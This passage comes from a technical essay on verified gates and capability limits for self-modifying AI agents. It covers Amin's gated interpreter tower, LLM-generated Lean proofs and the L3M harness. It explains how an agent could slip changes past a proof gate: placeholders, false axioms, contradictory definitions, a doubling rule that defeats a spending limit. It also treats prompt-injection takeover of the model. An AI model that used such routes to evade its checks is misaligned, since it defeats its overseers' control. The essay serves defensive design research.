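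The central theorem concerns a safety property P and an update rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. Under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. The proof is valid, but the theorem's assumptions do not fit an agent with a gate.

One assumption is that the update rule Φ can be any computable rule. The theorem applies only if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A gate with a sound checker and a correct policy prevents this, so the theorem does not apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a system limited to a small set of permitted changes can fall outside the theorem, but says it loses some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem doesn't establish how much capacity is lost, which a designer would need to know.

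The theorem also assumes that an update depends only on the function a program computes, not on its text. Real edits change the text, so "delete line 3" might remove the spending test from one program and a comment from another that computes the same function. Much real self-modification therefore falls outside the theorem. However, this objection does little to support running an agent without a gate, since Rice's theorem already rules out a procedure that correctly judges every possible new version.

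A third assumption is that a program that never returns anything is unsafe. This is odd, because such a program never overspends. But the theorem does not depend on this assumption, since the same proof works if the program that does nothing is safe and remains safe after the update.

A separate theorem about practical verifiers assumes that a verifier sees a program's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. A program can then behave well on those inputs and badly on all the others. This is a good argument against relying on tests. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many behaviours. But a proof checker doesn't inspect behaviours, and the one-line proof of `spend_ok` covers infinitely many combinations of b, c and L.

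The same mistake affects the paper's argument that an adequate supervisor of a general system must also be a general system, because a weaker one would see only part of the behaviour. That supervisor would then need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But a proof checker can be far weaker than the proposer, because the proposer has the harder job of finding the proof.

The conclusion also has a counterexample. Suppose version n of the spending routine approves a purchase only if c ≤ L − b and c ≤ n, and the agent replaces version n with version n + 1 every day. The agent's behaviour never settles, since each new version approves a purchase that the last one would have refused. Yet one proof covers all the versions, because the condition c ≤ n can only block purchases. The paper's conclusion does not follow from its theorem, because a question that no algorithm can answer for all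 programs may still have an easy answer for the versions that one agent goes through.

Gumbau Mezquita is right that no verifier can accept every safe program, reject every unsafe one and always finish. Proof-carrying code gives up on accepting every safe program. In the paper's account, this keeps the verifier fast but prevents the agent from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

### Tests, types, contracts and proofs

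A gate could accept less than a full proof for less critical changes. The table compares four kinds of evidence for the `spend` routine.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The total stays within L for the values tried | Choosing and running the cases |
| Ordinary types | The inputs and the result are numbers | Annotations, and some rewriting of safe code |
| A contract checked by a solver | The total stays within L for all values | Writing the contract, and helping the solver when it gets stuck |
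| A full proof | The same, and properties that a solver cannot prove alone | Finding the proof |

Tests give the weakest assurance. The version of `spend` that always pays passes a test with L = 10, b = 2 and c = 3, and any other test in which the agent has enough money left. Testing more of the code doesn't reliably help. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a February 2026 report on machine-written proofs, cites a study of about 100 large Java systems that found no meaningful relationship between test coverage and the number of bugs reported after release.

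Types are cheap because the compiler checks them automatically, but ordinary types cannot express b ≤ L. Necula and Lee ran into this limit with Modula-3, a type-safe language. Its types could not tell the compiler that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so the compiler left in run-time checks that a proof would have made unnecessary. (Lean's types can express such facts, but then checking the type amounts to checking a proof.)

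A contract states what a function requires and what it guarantees, and a solver tries to prove automatically that the code fulfils it. Solvers are good at simple arithmetic, such as the spending obligation, but less dependable when the proof needs a loop invariant or some other new idea. A solver that answers only yes or no becomes part of the trusted base, but it can remain untrusted, like any other proposer, if it produces a proof that a small checker can examine.

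Full proofs have taken a lot of work. Theorem Labs surveyed large verification projects, including the operating-system kernel seL4, and found a median of about 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. The effort also depends on the property being proved. According to *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay on how AI agents could exchange code safely, proving exactly what a program computes usually takes the most work. Proving that a program stays within its own part of memory takes much less, because safe programming languages automate most of the job.

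A digital signature takes even less work, but it proves only where the code came from. The essay describes how a new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and added a vulnerability that took effect only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. That maintainer's signature would have been genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the vulnerability.

### What language models can prove

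Language models are making full proofs easier to produce. Theorem Labs had a mixture of leading models translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq into Lean. For each of the book's 1,276 statements, including definitions and theorems, the models had to prove that the translation was equivalent to the original. They did not have to translate the book's own proofs.

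The models completed 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without human help. Six of the other 39 were very hard and blocked the rest. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33. The result contains about 25,000 lines of Lean and 215,000 lines of equivalence proofs.

Theorem Labs estimates that the work would have taken people 2.75 years, and so claims a speed-up of more than 350 times on the proofs. The models clearly saved a lot of labour, but the exact multiple is unreliable. Theorem Labs attributes 2.5 of those years to writing the 215,000 lines of proof at the historical rate of 2,558 lines a year, but at that rate they would take 84 years. The historical rate counts lines of verified code, not lines of proof, and 2.5 years roughly matches the 6,000 lines of the original Rocq. The 15-hour figure also excludes the time spent building the translation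 system.

The conditions were also favourable. The textbook was probably in the models' training data, although the equivalence proofs were a new task. More important for a gate, the models worked on one statement at a time and could rely on verified translations of everything that statement depended on. No model succeeded when it tried to handle more than nine dependencies at once. Most statements longer than about 17 lines counted as hard or extreme. To prove its changes, an agent should therefore make them small and keep the interfaces between its parts stable.

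The system generated the specification for each statement from the original, so nobody had to write one by hand. This was possible because a correct translation must preserve the original's meaning. The same approach would suit an agent that makes its code faster or tidier without changing what the code does, since the old version serves as the specification for the new one. If the agent adds a new ability, someone still has to decide what that ability may and may not do.

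### Submissions that only look proved

A proposer that fails to find a proof may submit something that resembles one. In Lean, a file with `sorry` in place of a proof still compiles, with a warning. Rocq has a similar command, `Admitted`. An added axiom is harder to spot because it produces no warning:

```
axiom budget_fact (b c L : Nat) : b + c ≤ L

theorem always_pay_ok (b c L : Nat)
    (h : b ≤ L) : b + c ≤ L :=
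  budget_fact b c L
```

This "proves" that the version of `spend` without a test is safe. But the axiom is false, since it implies that 13 ≤ 10, and the agent could reuse it to get any change past the gate.

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The list for `always_pay_ok` would include `budget_fact`, and placeholders also appear in such lists. The gate should itself generate the list from the compiled result, because a submitted file can alter what Lean displays, and then compare it with the axioms the gate's owner permits.

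Theorem Labs' grader checks that each proof is valid, proves the required statement and uses no unsupported assumptions. It also needs to check for contradictory definitions. If the Rocq source assumes that the real numbers exist and lists their properties without constructing them, a model could define the real numbers in Lean as the empty set and keep the assumption that they are not empty. That contradiction would make every equivalence easy to prove, and a list of axioms wouldn't reveal it because the source had already made the same assumptions.

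The required statement can also be too easy to prove. Theorem Labs could not just require a reversible mapping between the proofs of the original statement and those of its translation, because any two true statements pass that test in Lean. "True" would have counted as a faithful translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", so the grader also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. A gate that requires proof that a new version is equivalent to the old one needs a similarly strict definition of "equivalent". Otherwise, an agent could pass it with a program that has little in common with the original.

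## Guarding the interpreter's own rules

The proof of `spend_ok` assumes that `+` adds and `-` subtracts. An agent that can rewrite the interpreter's rule for applying functions can make this assumption false without changing the code, the theorem or the proof. Suppose it wraps the rule to double every numeric result. With a limit of 10 and 8 already spent, a purchase costing 3 should be rejected. But `(- L b)` evaluates to 4 instead of 2, so `spend` approves the purchase and the agent has spent 11.

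The simplest defence is to freeze the interpreter. Amin instead lets a program replace the application rule, but only if a machine-checked proof shows that the new rule preserves every result of the original. Of the published systems, Amin's seems closest to a lambda-calculus kernel with verified critical operations.

### Programs that can rewrite their interpreter

An interpreter is a program, so another interpreter can run it. In a reflective tower, the user's program is at level 0, its interpreter is at level 1, the interpreter running that one is at level 2, and so on without end. A program can go up a level, where the interpreter below is ordinary data, and come back down. Wand and Friedman, in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, call the move up reification, which turns program into data, and the move down reflection, which turns data back into program.

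Brian Cantwell Smith's language 3-LISP introduced such towers in the early 1980s. Two successors, Brown and Blond, gave a program access to the state of its own computation. According to Asai (2011), a third language, Black, added the ability to change the interpreter itself. An earlier interpreter by Jefferson and Friedman also allowed this, but it was extremely slow because it actually ran one interpreter on top of another. In Purple, a later tower by Amin and Rompf (2018), every aspect of the language's meaning can change while a program runs.

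*Duplication and Partial Evaluation* (Asai, Matsuoka and Yonezawa, 1996) describes Black as a version of Scheme in which the parts of each interpreter are variables one level up. The variable `base-eval` holds the procedure that evaluates expressions, and `base-apply` holds the one that applies functions. A special form, which Amin abbreviates to `em`, runs an expression one level up, where it can assign a new value to either variable. In one session, a user replaced `base-eval` with a version that prints each expression before evaluating it. The next input, `(car (cons 1 2))`, still returned 1, but the interpreter first printed six lines, one for each expression it evaluated.

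No finite machine can run an infinite tower of interpreters, so Asai and colleagues compiled the built-in parts of Black's interpreters. A program can replace one of these parts but can't change how it works inside. If a program goes up two levels and changes how functions are applied there, the built-in parts of the level 1 interpreter still work as before.

The compiled code finds replacements through hooks, where it looks up the current version of a part before calling it. Removing a part's hook makes that part impossible to replace. Asai and colleagues mention this as a way to gain speed, but it would also let a designer choose which operations an agent can change. Amin's tower leaves only the application rule and, from the level above, the gate's policy open to change.

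### Why reflective towers resist proof

Programmers often reason about code by replacing one piece with an equal one. Since (λx. x) 0 reduces to 0, they expect to be able to replace it with 0 anywhere. Two terms are contextually equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes a program's result.

Fexprs are functions that receive their arguments as unevaluated code. In *The Theory of Fexprs Is Trivial* (1998), Mitchell Wand proved that if the pure lambda calculus includes fexprs, two terms are contextually equivalent only when they are identical up to the renaming of bound variables. For example, a fexpr `size` that counts the symbols in its argument gives a larger number for (λx. x) 0 than for 0, so the two terms are no longer interchangeable. A compiler that simplified (λx. x) 0 to 0 could then change what a program does, and a proof that used the same equation could be wrong.

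The result does not apply to every language that lets programs handle code as data. DAY (2012) asked in a forum thread, *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*, whether Scheme's `quote` and `eval` have the same effect as fexprs. John Cowan thought they do not, because Scheme's `eval` normally cannot access the variables of the program that calls it.

Black offers no such separation, since a program can assign to `base-apply` by name. Two copies of the same text can therefore give different results, a further problem that Wand's theorem does not cover. For example, `(+ 1 2)` may be 3 before a change to the rule and 6 after it. An equation between programs then holds only for a particular state of the interpreter.

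Amin sees the same weakness in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's early-1980s program, whose heuristics produced new heuristics with nothing to ensure they were sound. In her account, researchers then retreated to safer techniques such as macros because they had no practical way to check reflective changes. She argues that proof checkers now make this checking practical, and that language models can propose the changes and write the proofs.

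### A gate around the application rule

The roles of substrate, gate and proposer leave a designer several choices. In her main example, Amin makes them as follows:

| Choice | Amin's gated tower |
|---|---|
| What can change | A tower of interpreters modelled on Black |
| The kind of change | Assigning a new value to `base-apply` |
| The evidence | A proof that Lean's kernel has checked |
| The policy for each change | The new rule conservatively extends the base rule |
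| The guarantee over all changes | The rule in use always conservatively extends the base rule |

A gate stands between each level and the next. To propose a new rule called `multn`, a program at level 0 runs `(em (set! base-apply multn))`, and the following happens:

1. The `em` form lifts the assignment to level 1, where `base-apply` is a variable.
2. The gate between levels 0 and 1 applies the policy to the proposed rule.
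3. If the gate admits the rule, `base-apply` at level 1 takes its new value.
4. Every later function call at level 0 goes through the new rule.

A program can also nest one `em` inside another. The next gate up then checks the proposal, and if the gate admits it, the proposal changes how level 1 applies its functions.

The policy needs an exact definition. Let B(f, a) be the result when the base rule applies f to the arguments a. On some calls B fails, for example when f is not a function. A new rule N conservatively extends B when the following holds for every f, a and v:

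if B(f, a) succeeds with value v, then N(f, a) succeeds with value v.

The definition places no condition on N where B fails.

Amin's example of an acceptable rule, taken from Black, turns numbers into multipliers. Normally `(2 3 4)` is an error, because 2 is not a function. Under the new rule it means 2 × 3 × 4. A simplified version looks like this:

```
(em
  (let ((old-apply base-apply))
    (set! base-apply
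      (lambda (f args)
        (if (number? f)
            (product (cons f args))
            (old-apply f args))))))
```

This rule conservatively extends the base rule. Suppose the base rule returns v for a call to f. Then f is a built-in procedure or a closure, because the base rule reports an error for anything else. Neither is a number, so the test fails and the new rule passes the call to the base rule, which returns v.

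The doubling wrapper has no such proof. The base rule succeeds on `(+ 1 2)` with value 3, and the wrapper returns 6. This one call makes the required statement false. The table shows what happens when the multiplier goes in first and the doubling wrapper goes on top of it, with a gate that accepts everything:

| Call | Base rule | With the multiplier | With doubling on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(+ 1 2)` | 3 | 3 | 6 |
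| `(2 3 4)` | fails | 24 | 48 |

The policy also blocks the earlier attack on `may-send?`, because the original function returned false for some emails and a conservative extension has to return false for them too.

### What the Lean proofs establish

Amin has published several versions of the tower on GitHub under the name namin. The easiest to follow is *lean-emerald*, which rebuilds an earlier version of about 19,000 lines in about 3,600 and contains no `sorry`.

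Most of the saving comes from how *lean-emerald* represents closures. In Black, a closure refers to variables that a program can change later. The multiplier calls `old-apply`, for example, so a program that could reach that variable might change what an approved rule does without changing the rule. In *lean-emerald*, a closure contains its own copy of the values it needs, so an approved rule can't change in this way. The earlier version has shared memory and needed two files, totaling about 9,400 lines, that the rebuild made unnecessary. An agent written in an ordinary language such as Python also has shared, changeable memory, so a proof about a real agent would probably resemble the longer version.

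Amin's first result is the certificate for the multiplier, which follows the argument above with one extra case because the base rule can itself be the function in a call. The wrapper's own code has to call `number?`, and if that call went through the new rule, it would start the wrapper again, and so on forever. In Black, the rule at level 2 would handle the call, but in the simplified version the wrapper uses a direct form of application that bypasses the replaceable rule. This direct form is part of the evaluator, so part of function application stays fixed even here.

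The second result, Amin's Theorem 1, covers every sequence of changes. A tower is good if the rule at each level conservatively extends the base rule. The theorem is that if the tower starts out good and the gate admits only changes with approved certificates, every tower a program can reach is also good. The proof is the usual induction for an invariant. The initial tower is good, and each step that can alter the tower keeps it good. These steps are installing a rule, changing a policy, and creating a new level when a program first reaches it.

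The definition of a good tower covers only rules. Theorem 2 connects it to the results of programs, first for one call and then for a whole program. Effect-free programs do not change the rules or policies while they run. The theorem guarantees that if such a program returns v in a tower where every level uses the base rule, it also returns v in any good tower.

Theorem 2 keeps the proofs in an agent's own code valid after approved changes to the interpreter. When `spend` receives three numbers, it returns a total under the base rule, so it must return the same total after any series of such changes. The theorem `spend_ok` therefore remains true of the running code. Without Theorem 2, the agent would have to prove `spend_ok` again after every change to the application rule.

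Theorem 2 has to be restricted to effect-free programs because it compares a base tower, whose gate accepts everything, with a good tower, whose gate accepts only approved rules. A program that installs the doubling wrapper and then computes `(+ 1 2)` returns 6 in the base tower, but it can't return 6 in the good tower because the gate refuses the wrapper. When a program rewrites the rules while running, Theorem 1 still guarantees that the rules stay good, but nothing guarantees that the program's result matches the base tower's. An agent could work within this restriction by alternating between changing its interpreter and running effect-free code.

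Amin also had to handle programs that never finish. Ordinary proofs about a function in Lean require that the function always return, but an interpreter for a language with loops may run forever. Her evaluator therefore takes an extra number, called fuel, that limits how far it can go, and it fails if the fuel runs out. The multiplier tests whether f is a number before passing the call on, so it may need more fuel than the base rule to reach the same answer. Amin proved that adding fuel never changes a successful result, so she could compare two evaluations by giving both enough fuel.

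The new rule is therefore guaranteed to return v, given enough fuel. A running system with a fixed fuel limit could still lose old results, because a program that barely finished within the limit under the old rule might run out of fuel under the new one. A rule that takes a million extra steps to return each answer also counts as a conservative extension.

Three further theorems concern Wand's problem. The first shows that (λx. x) 0 and 0 give the same result whichever gate the tower has. The second shows that every effect-free expression evaluates the same under any two gates, and the third shows that if two effect-free terms agree under one gate, they agree under all of them. These results are modest. The evaluator consults the gate only when a program tries to change a rule or a policy, so the choice of gate should make no difference to a program that does neither. Wand's question concerned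 the two terms placed inside any larger program, including one that inspects or changes the interpreter. Amin lists which equations survive gated reflection as an open question.

### When Lean checks the proof

The gate in *lean-emerald* demands a proof but does not appear to check it at the time it admits a rule. An approval is a record that combines a proposed rule with a proof that the rule conservatively extends the base rule. Lean's kernel checks this proof when someone builds the project. A record for the doubling wrapper would need a proof of a false statement, so the build would fail unless the proof used a placeholder or a false axiom.

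The runtime gate takes a level number and two values, none of which is a proof, and returns true or false. Whoever starts the tower supplies a list of approvals, and the gate apparently only checks whether one matches the proposed rule. In Amin's tests, a gate admits the multiplier when its approval is on the list but refuses it when the list is empty, even though the proof exists. The same test gate refuses the doubling wrapper because no approval matches it, which doesn't require detecting that the wrapper is harmful.

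The comparison has to be exact, or an unapproved rule could pass for an approved one. Amin wrote her own equality test for values and lemmas that connect it to true equality. Because the comparison is exact, the gate also rejects a rule that behaves just like an approved one but has slightly different code.

A self-modifying agent would need a more flexible gate, because someone would have to add an approval, rebuild the project and restart the tower each time the agent proposed a new rule. A gate for a live agent would instead call a proof checker on each proposal and reject unfamiliar axioms, as described earlier for ordinary code. Theorem 1 should still hold when the list of approvals grows, because it applies to any list and can start from any good tower.

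This code shows that the central theorems can be proved for a rule as basic as function application, but it is still unknown how hard such proofs would be for the interpreter of a full programming language. The code includes 23 checks in eight short scenes. It contains neither an agent nor a language model that proposes changes, and its language cannot read files or send messages.

### What a conservative extension can still break

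A conservative extension preserves old results but can still give the agent new abilities. Under the base rule, a text string in the position of a function is an error, so an extension could run the string as a command on the computer, which would let the agent delete files. Every program that used to work would still give the same answer.

Existing safety checks may rely on certain calls failing, so a new rule can be dangerous even if it adds no obviously new power. For example, the cost in `(spend 8 "5" 10)` is text by mistake. The base rule fails when `<=` receives text, so the purchase doesn't go through. Suppose a new rule makes `<=` return true whenever one of its inputs is text, and makes `+` convert text to a number. Both calls used to fail, so this is a conservative extension. But `spend` now approves the purchase and returns 13, over the limit of 10. The theorem `spend_ok` is still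 true, but it covers only natural numbers.

The `may-send?` function has the same weakness if it blocks an email by stopping with an error instead of returning false. The policy treats that error like any other failed call, so it allows a new rule to return true instead. Under conservative extension, safety checks should therefore return a refusal as an ordinary value. The original `spend` does this by returning the old total when a purchase doesn't fit.

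Even where the base rule succeeds, the definition compares only the values returned. A rule that returned 3 for `(+ 1 2)` and also sent the numbers to a stranger would satisfy it. This can't happen in *lean-emerald* because its language can't send anything, but in a real agent the policy would have to compare outside actions as well as results.

The policy can also be too strict. If the base rule returns a wrong answer, a conservative extension has to return the same wrong answer. The agent can't repair the bug through the gate, so the owner of the policy has to intervene.

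In lean-emerald, a change must agree with the original rule, whereas in namin's *lean-grey*, another formalisation of the tower, it must agree with the rule in use at the time. Suppose the multiplier is in place and the agent proposes that numbers should add instead, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 9. The new rule conservatively extends the original rule, which fails on this call, but not the current rule, which returns 24.

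Comparison with the current rule protects programs that depend on the multiplier, but it also makes every admitted addition permanent, including harmful ones. Comparison with the original seems better for a self-modifying agent because it allows a mistaken addition to be withdrawn, though code that used the addition will need new proofs.

### Other policies a gate could demand

The gate in *lean-grey* can use a condition that is easier to understand. Each new rule has a guard, which picks out certain calls, and a handler, which deals with them. All other calls go to the old rule. If the guard never picks a call on which the old rule succeeds, the new rule is a conservative extension. The multiplier passes because its guard picks only calls with a number in the function position.

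This condition rules out some harmless changes. A faster version of an existing function would have to pick calls on which the old rule succeeds, so it would violate the condition even if its answers were identical. Checking the condition also requires a proof in general, because there are infinitely many calls. A program can test the guard on a finite sample of calls, but it would probably miss a guard that picked only `(+ 123456 1)`.

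Amin proved that if every policy in the tower is sound, whatever the rules are, then running any program leaves a tower that conservatively extends the one before. Unlike Theorem 2, this covers programs that install rules as they run, but it describes what happens to the tower, not the program's result. She also showed that the assumption about policies can't be dropped, because under a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a rule that makes built-in functions return 0.

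Amin suggests that a gate could enforce other policies, such as requiring each change to pass a type checker, meet a written specification or avoid unsafe constructs. These policies might guarantee that the system never crashes or never confuses one type of value with another. Two related projects apply the pattern outside interpreters. In *defeater*, by namin, a proposer adds exceptions to the conclusions of a theory, each with a certificate that the exception is sound. In *reviser*, the changes are new methods of updating a set of beliefs, and each needs a proof that it satisfies the AGM postulates, a standard list of conditions for rational belief change. In the full versions of both projects, a language model is meant to act as the proposer.

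For an agent that rewrites its own application rule, conservative extension could be the starting point, with a second condition for failures that matter to safety. Let F be a set of calls on which the base rule fails. The policy could require that:

1. if B(f, a) succeeds with value v, then N(f, a) succeeds with value v;
2. if the call of f on a is in F, then N(f, a) fails.

If F is empty, this is ordinary conservative extension. If F contains every call on which B fails, N can never succeed where B failed, so the agent gains no new abilities through the rule. The useful policies lie between these extremes. To protect `spend`, for example, F could contain every call that gives text to `+`, `-` or `<=`. The multiplier would still pass, but the rule that let through the purchase costing "5" would be rejected.

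Whoever chooses F can easily leave out a failure that a safety check relies on. A more cautious designer could put every failing call in F except those on a short list of approved additions, such as calls with a number in the function position. Neither approach limits what a new rule does to files or networks while it produces an answer. To limit those effects, the policy would have to restrict outside actions directly, or the agent's programs would need capability tokens, which are unforgeable values required to perform such actions.

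## Limiting what agent-written code can reach

Suppose an agent writes a program that counts the TODO comments in a software project, the notes programmers leave about unfinished work. To prove the count correct, someone would first have to specify what a TODO comment is, and the agent's next program would need a different specification. But a wrong count does little harm. It matters more that the program can't delete the project or send it to a stranger, and one such limit can cover every program the agent writes.

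L3M, the Lean harness that Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon released in September 2026, works this way. Its agents write their own tools in Lean too. A new tool can use only the permissions the agent already has, so the agent can become more capable without gaining authority.

### From a grant to a system call

A grant is a record of what an agent may do, with separate entries for using Git, fetching web pages, starting other agents and so on. A human writes the first agent's grant. Suppose it lets the agent work in one project folder and fetch pages from docs.example.org. A request for a web page then goes through five steps:

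1. When the agent starts, L3M creates a capability token for each permission in the grant. The network token contains the list of permitted hosts, in this case only docs.example.org. If the grant leaves out Git, the agent gets no Git token.
2. L3M compares the tokens with the needs of each tool and tells the model only about the tools it can use.
3. The model asks the web tool for a page, and the tool checks the address against the hosts in the token.
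4. The tool passes the token and the address to an effect class, which is a set of operations on one part of the outside world.
5. The provider, the trusted code behind the effect class, checks the address again and makes the system call.

In simplified form, the Lean code for the token and the effect class looks like this:

```
structure NetToken where
  private make ::
  hosts : List Host

class NetEffects (m : Type → Type) where
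  fetch : NetToken → Url → m Page
```

The word `private` allows only the module that defines the token to create one, and the type of `fetch` requires a token for every call. The letter `m` stands for the environment in which the tool will run. The tool's code has to work for any `m` that offers `fetch`, so `fetch` is the only outside action it can take. Similarly, a function that reverses any list can't add up the items, because the items might not be numbers.

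Lean code can bypass a private constructor, so L3M also inspects the code at every build, after Lean has expanded all abbreviations. It rejects any token created outside its own module, and any file write or new process outside a short list of trusted modules. These checks are ordinary trusted code, and nobody has proved that they catch every forgery.

Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker can take over the model completely, for example by planting instructions on a web page. The attacker can then make the model request anything, but the model still has only the tokens that L3M created from the grant.

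### Three checks on a program that counts TODOs

The agent can write the search once, in a file called `todos.lean`, which becomes a tool the next time the agent starts. Without this tool, the agent would have to read the project file by file, with several model calls for each. The agent needs no special permission to write `todos.lean`, because the code in it doesn't run until L3M loads it. L3M then makes three checks.

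The seal requires the file to be a single expression, without proof tactics or compiler options. L3M checks this before Lean fully processes the expression, because that processing can run code, and rejecting the file afterwards would not undo the effects. L3M then rejects unsafe definitions, forged tokens and any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, which also rules out `sorry`.

The type check limits which effects the program can use. Each program declares a footprint, the list of effect classes it needs, and Lean gives it only the operations in those classes. The TODO program declares the class for reading files, so it would not type-check if its code also fetched a web page.

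The last check compares the footprint with what L3M permits. Programs may use eleven effect classes, which include web access and starting other agents but not running shell commands. L3M offers a program to the model only if the agent's tokens cover the program's footprint.

The table shows how these checks would treat some changes to the TODO program.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| It calls Lean's own file-writing function | The seal rejects it |
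| It fetches a web page but declares only file reading | The type check rejects it |
| It declares web access, but the agent has no network token | L3M does not offer it as a tool |
| It declares web access, and the agent has a network token | L3M accepts it, and it can send the comments to any permitted host |
| It counts every TODO twice | L3M accepts it |

Proof-carrying code would need a separate proof for each of these programs. In L3M, the program's type also serves as its permission request, so the agent only has to write code that type-checks. A human can see what the program might access by reading its footprint instead of its code.

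### The same limit in other languages

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) states almost the same principle, that an agent may change what it can ask for but not what it may affect. The system enforces this in Python each time the agent tries to act. An action goes ahead only if the agent holds the right capability, the current task allows the action, the budget covers it, and a fixed policy or a human approves it. Human approval can't make up for a missing capability. In tests with scripted scenarios, Zhang recorded no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases.

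Run-time checks work for code in any language, but they protect only the actions that go through them. A type check covers every path through a program before it runs, including paths that no test would reach. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) requires an agent's programs to type-check together with the developer's code, so one policy covers both. *LACUNA* (2026) type-checks generated code before inserting it into a running Scala program. Its evaluation includes about 400 test cases that pair host code with good or faulty snippets.

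Scala also needs something like L3M's seal. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes compiling agents' code in a restricted mode without type casts or reflection, because either can stop the compiler from tracking a capability. A type system therefore limits what code can reach only if the code can't bypass it. In L3M, Lean's proof checker also verifies theorems about the harness's own checks.

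### What the theorems cover

Each of L3M's main theorems concerns one check in the code that runs. Lean's kernel has verified the proofs, but each theorem depends on other parts of the system to be effective.

| Theorem, in words | What it depends on or leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders | The theorem covers the text of the path. The provider must refuse links that lead elsewhere |
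| L3M creates a token only for a permission in the grant | The build checks must prevent forgery |
| A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's | Grants can change later |
| A batch of loans never exceeds the parent's budget | Later loans and repayments are not covered |
| An accepted program directly names only permitted definitions | Lean's processing of the program and the providers must be correct |
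| By default, a tool whose effects no one can undo and no token limits always goes to review | The reviewer can be wrong |
| Undoing a recorded file edit restores the old contents | Git must return the data that it stored |

The assumption about Git is an explicit hypothesis of the last theorem, but most of the other dependencies do not appear in the theorems.

The budget theorem is only part of an invariant. A budget is a number of model calls that a parent can lend to the agents it starts, known as its children. If the parent may spend p, lends c₁, …, cₙ to its children and has p′ left, then

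c₁ + … + cₙ + p′ ≤ p.

For example, if a parent agent has 100 calls and lends out 30 and 50, it has at most 20 left. To show that a whole family of agents never exceeds its limit, Eisenach and colleagues would also have to prove that every later loan, return and update preserves the total.

### Why the simple bound on descendants is false

Eisenach and colleagues proved in Lean that requiring each new agent's grant to lie within its parent's does not guarantee that every descendant's grant lies within the first agent's. This can fail even for a direct child.

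The exception arises because each agent automatically owns its own Git branches, which its stored grant does not list. Suppose the first agent's stored grant contains only the project's main branch. The agent keeps unfinished work on its own branch and starts a child to continue that work, so it gives the child access to both branches. The child's grant now contains a branch missing from the first agent's stored grant, so the simple bound fails even though the parent gave the child only access it already had.

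The repaired theorem adds these automatic permissions. Let G(r) be the first agent's stored grant, G(d) the descendant's grant, and own(a) the branches and mail permissions that agent a has automatically. Then

G(d) ⊆ G(r) ∪ own(a₁) ∪ … ∪ own(aₖ),

where a₁, …, aₖ are all the descendant's ancestors, including the first agent.

A descendant can still have a permission that its parent lacks. An agent may change its grandchild's grant, and L3M compares the new grant with the agent's own. A grandparent with web access can therefore give that access to a grandchild whose parent lacks it. The theorem also stops applying once a human changes a descendant's grant, since a human may grant anything.

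What an agent's descendants can touch depends on the first grant and on their ancestors' own branches and mail permissions. Someone checking an agent's permissions could easily assume that the first grant is enough and be misled.

### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much useful work an agent could still do under these limits. They used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works at the command line and automatic tests grade the result. Every configuration used the same model, Claude Opus 5, with three attempts at each task and 75 minutes per attempt. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with all its permission checks switched off.

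L3M calls a tool "tame" if the harness can undo its effects or a token limits its reach in advance. Editing a project file is tame because L3M keeps the old version. Pushing to a Git server is tame because the token names the permitted servers, even though nobody can undo the push. Running a shell command is not tame.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Tokens per successful attempt (millions) |
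|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permissions bypassed | 59.5% | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 |
| L3M, tame tools only | 27.0% | 7.74 |
| L3M, tame tools, no agent-written programs | 24.3% | 6.17 |

(The tokens in this table are the pieces of text that a language model processes, not capability tokens.)

Removing the shell clearly hurt performance. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools deliver about two thirds of what the shell does (27.0 against 41.7). The tame configuration looks worse when counting successful attempts instead of tasks, with 18 successes to the shell configuration's 34, or slightly more than half as many.

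So far, there is much better evidence that L3M can admit agent-written programs under fixed permissions than that those programs help. The difference between 27.0% and 24.3% is one task, 10 out of 37 instead of 9. Five of the 18 successful tame attempts used such programs, but the agents might have solved those tasks without them.

The sample is too small to measure even the larger differences precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 10 successes out of 37 is roughly 15% to 43%. No whole number of tasks out of 37 gives 41.7%, but 15 out of 36 does, so one task may be missing from that row.

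The gap between Claude Code and L3M does not measure the effect of restricting authority either. Claude Code is a mature product, whereas nobody had tuned L3M's prompts, tool descriptions or handling of context. Claude Code's shell could also reach the internet, while L3M's ordinary shell had no network connection. L3M used about the same number of tokens with and without a shell, which suggests that much of its inefficiency comes from the harness itself.

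In other runs, a second model reviewed each shell command before it ran. Review made no clear difference to success rates, which were 40.5% and 43.2%, depending on whether unresolved disagreements counted as approval or refusal, but it roughly doubled the number of model calls in successful attempts. The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of reviewed commands, which would normally go to a human.

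Terminal-Bench measures useful work, so none of these results shows how well the restrictions withstand an attack.

### Harm within the permissions

Eisenach and colleagues prove facts about separate checks and argue informally that the checks work together, but they do not claim a safety theorem for a whole session. No theorem covers the whole process of loading an agent's program, either. A malicious file might affect the computer while Lean is still processing it, and only the design and some tests protect against this.

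Even if every check works, a permitted action can do harm. An agent that can read a password and push to a public repository can publish the password. An edit that looks harmless can introduce a bug, and undoing the edit doesn't help anyone the bug has already affected. The person who writes the grant can also make a poor choice, such as giving one agent both the company's private source code and unrestricted web access.

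One remedy is to divide the work. A private agent can read the source but has no network connection, and a researcher agent can use the web but cannot read the source. They communicate only by mail. Let S be the source, E everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and Z the public information available to both. If the private agent's mail has a fixed total length of k bytes, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8k bits,

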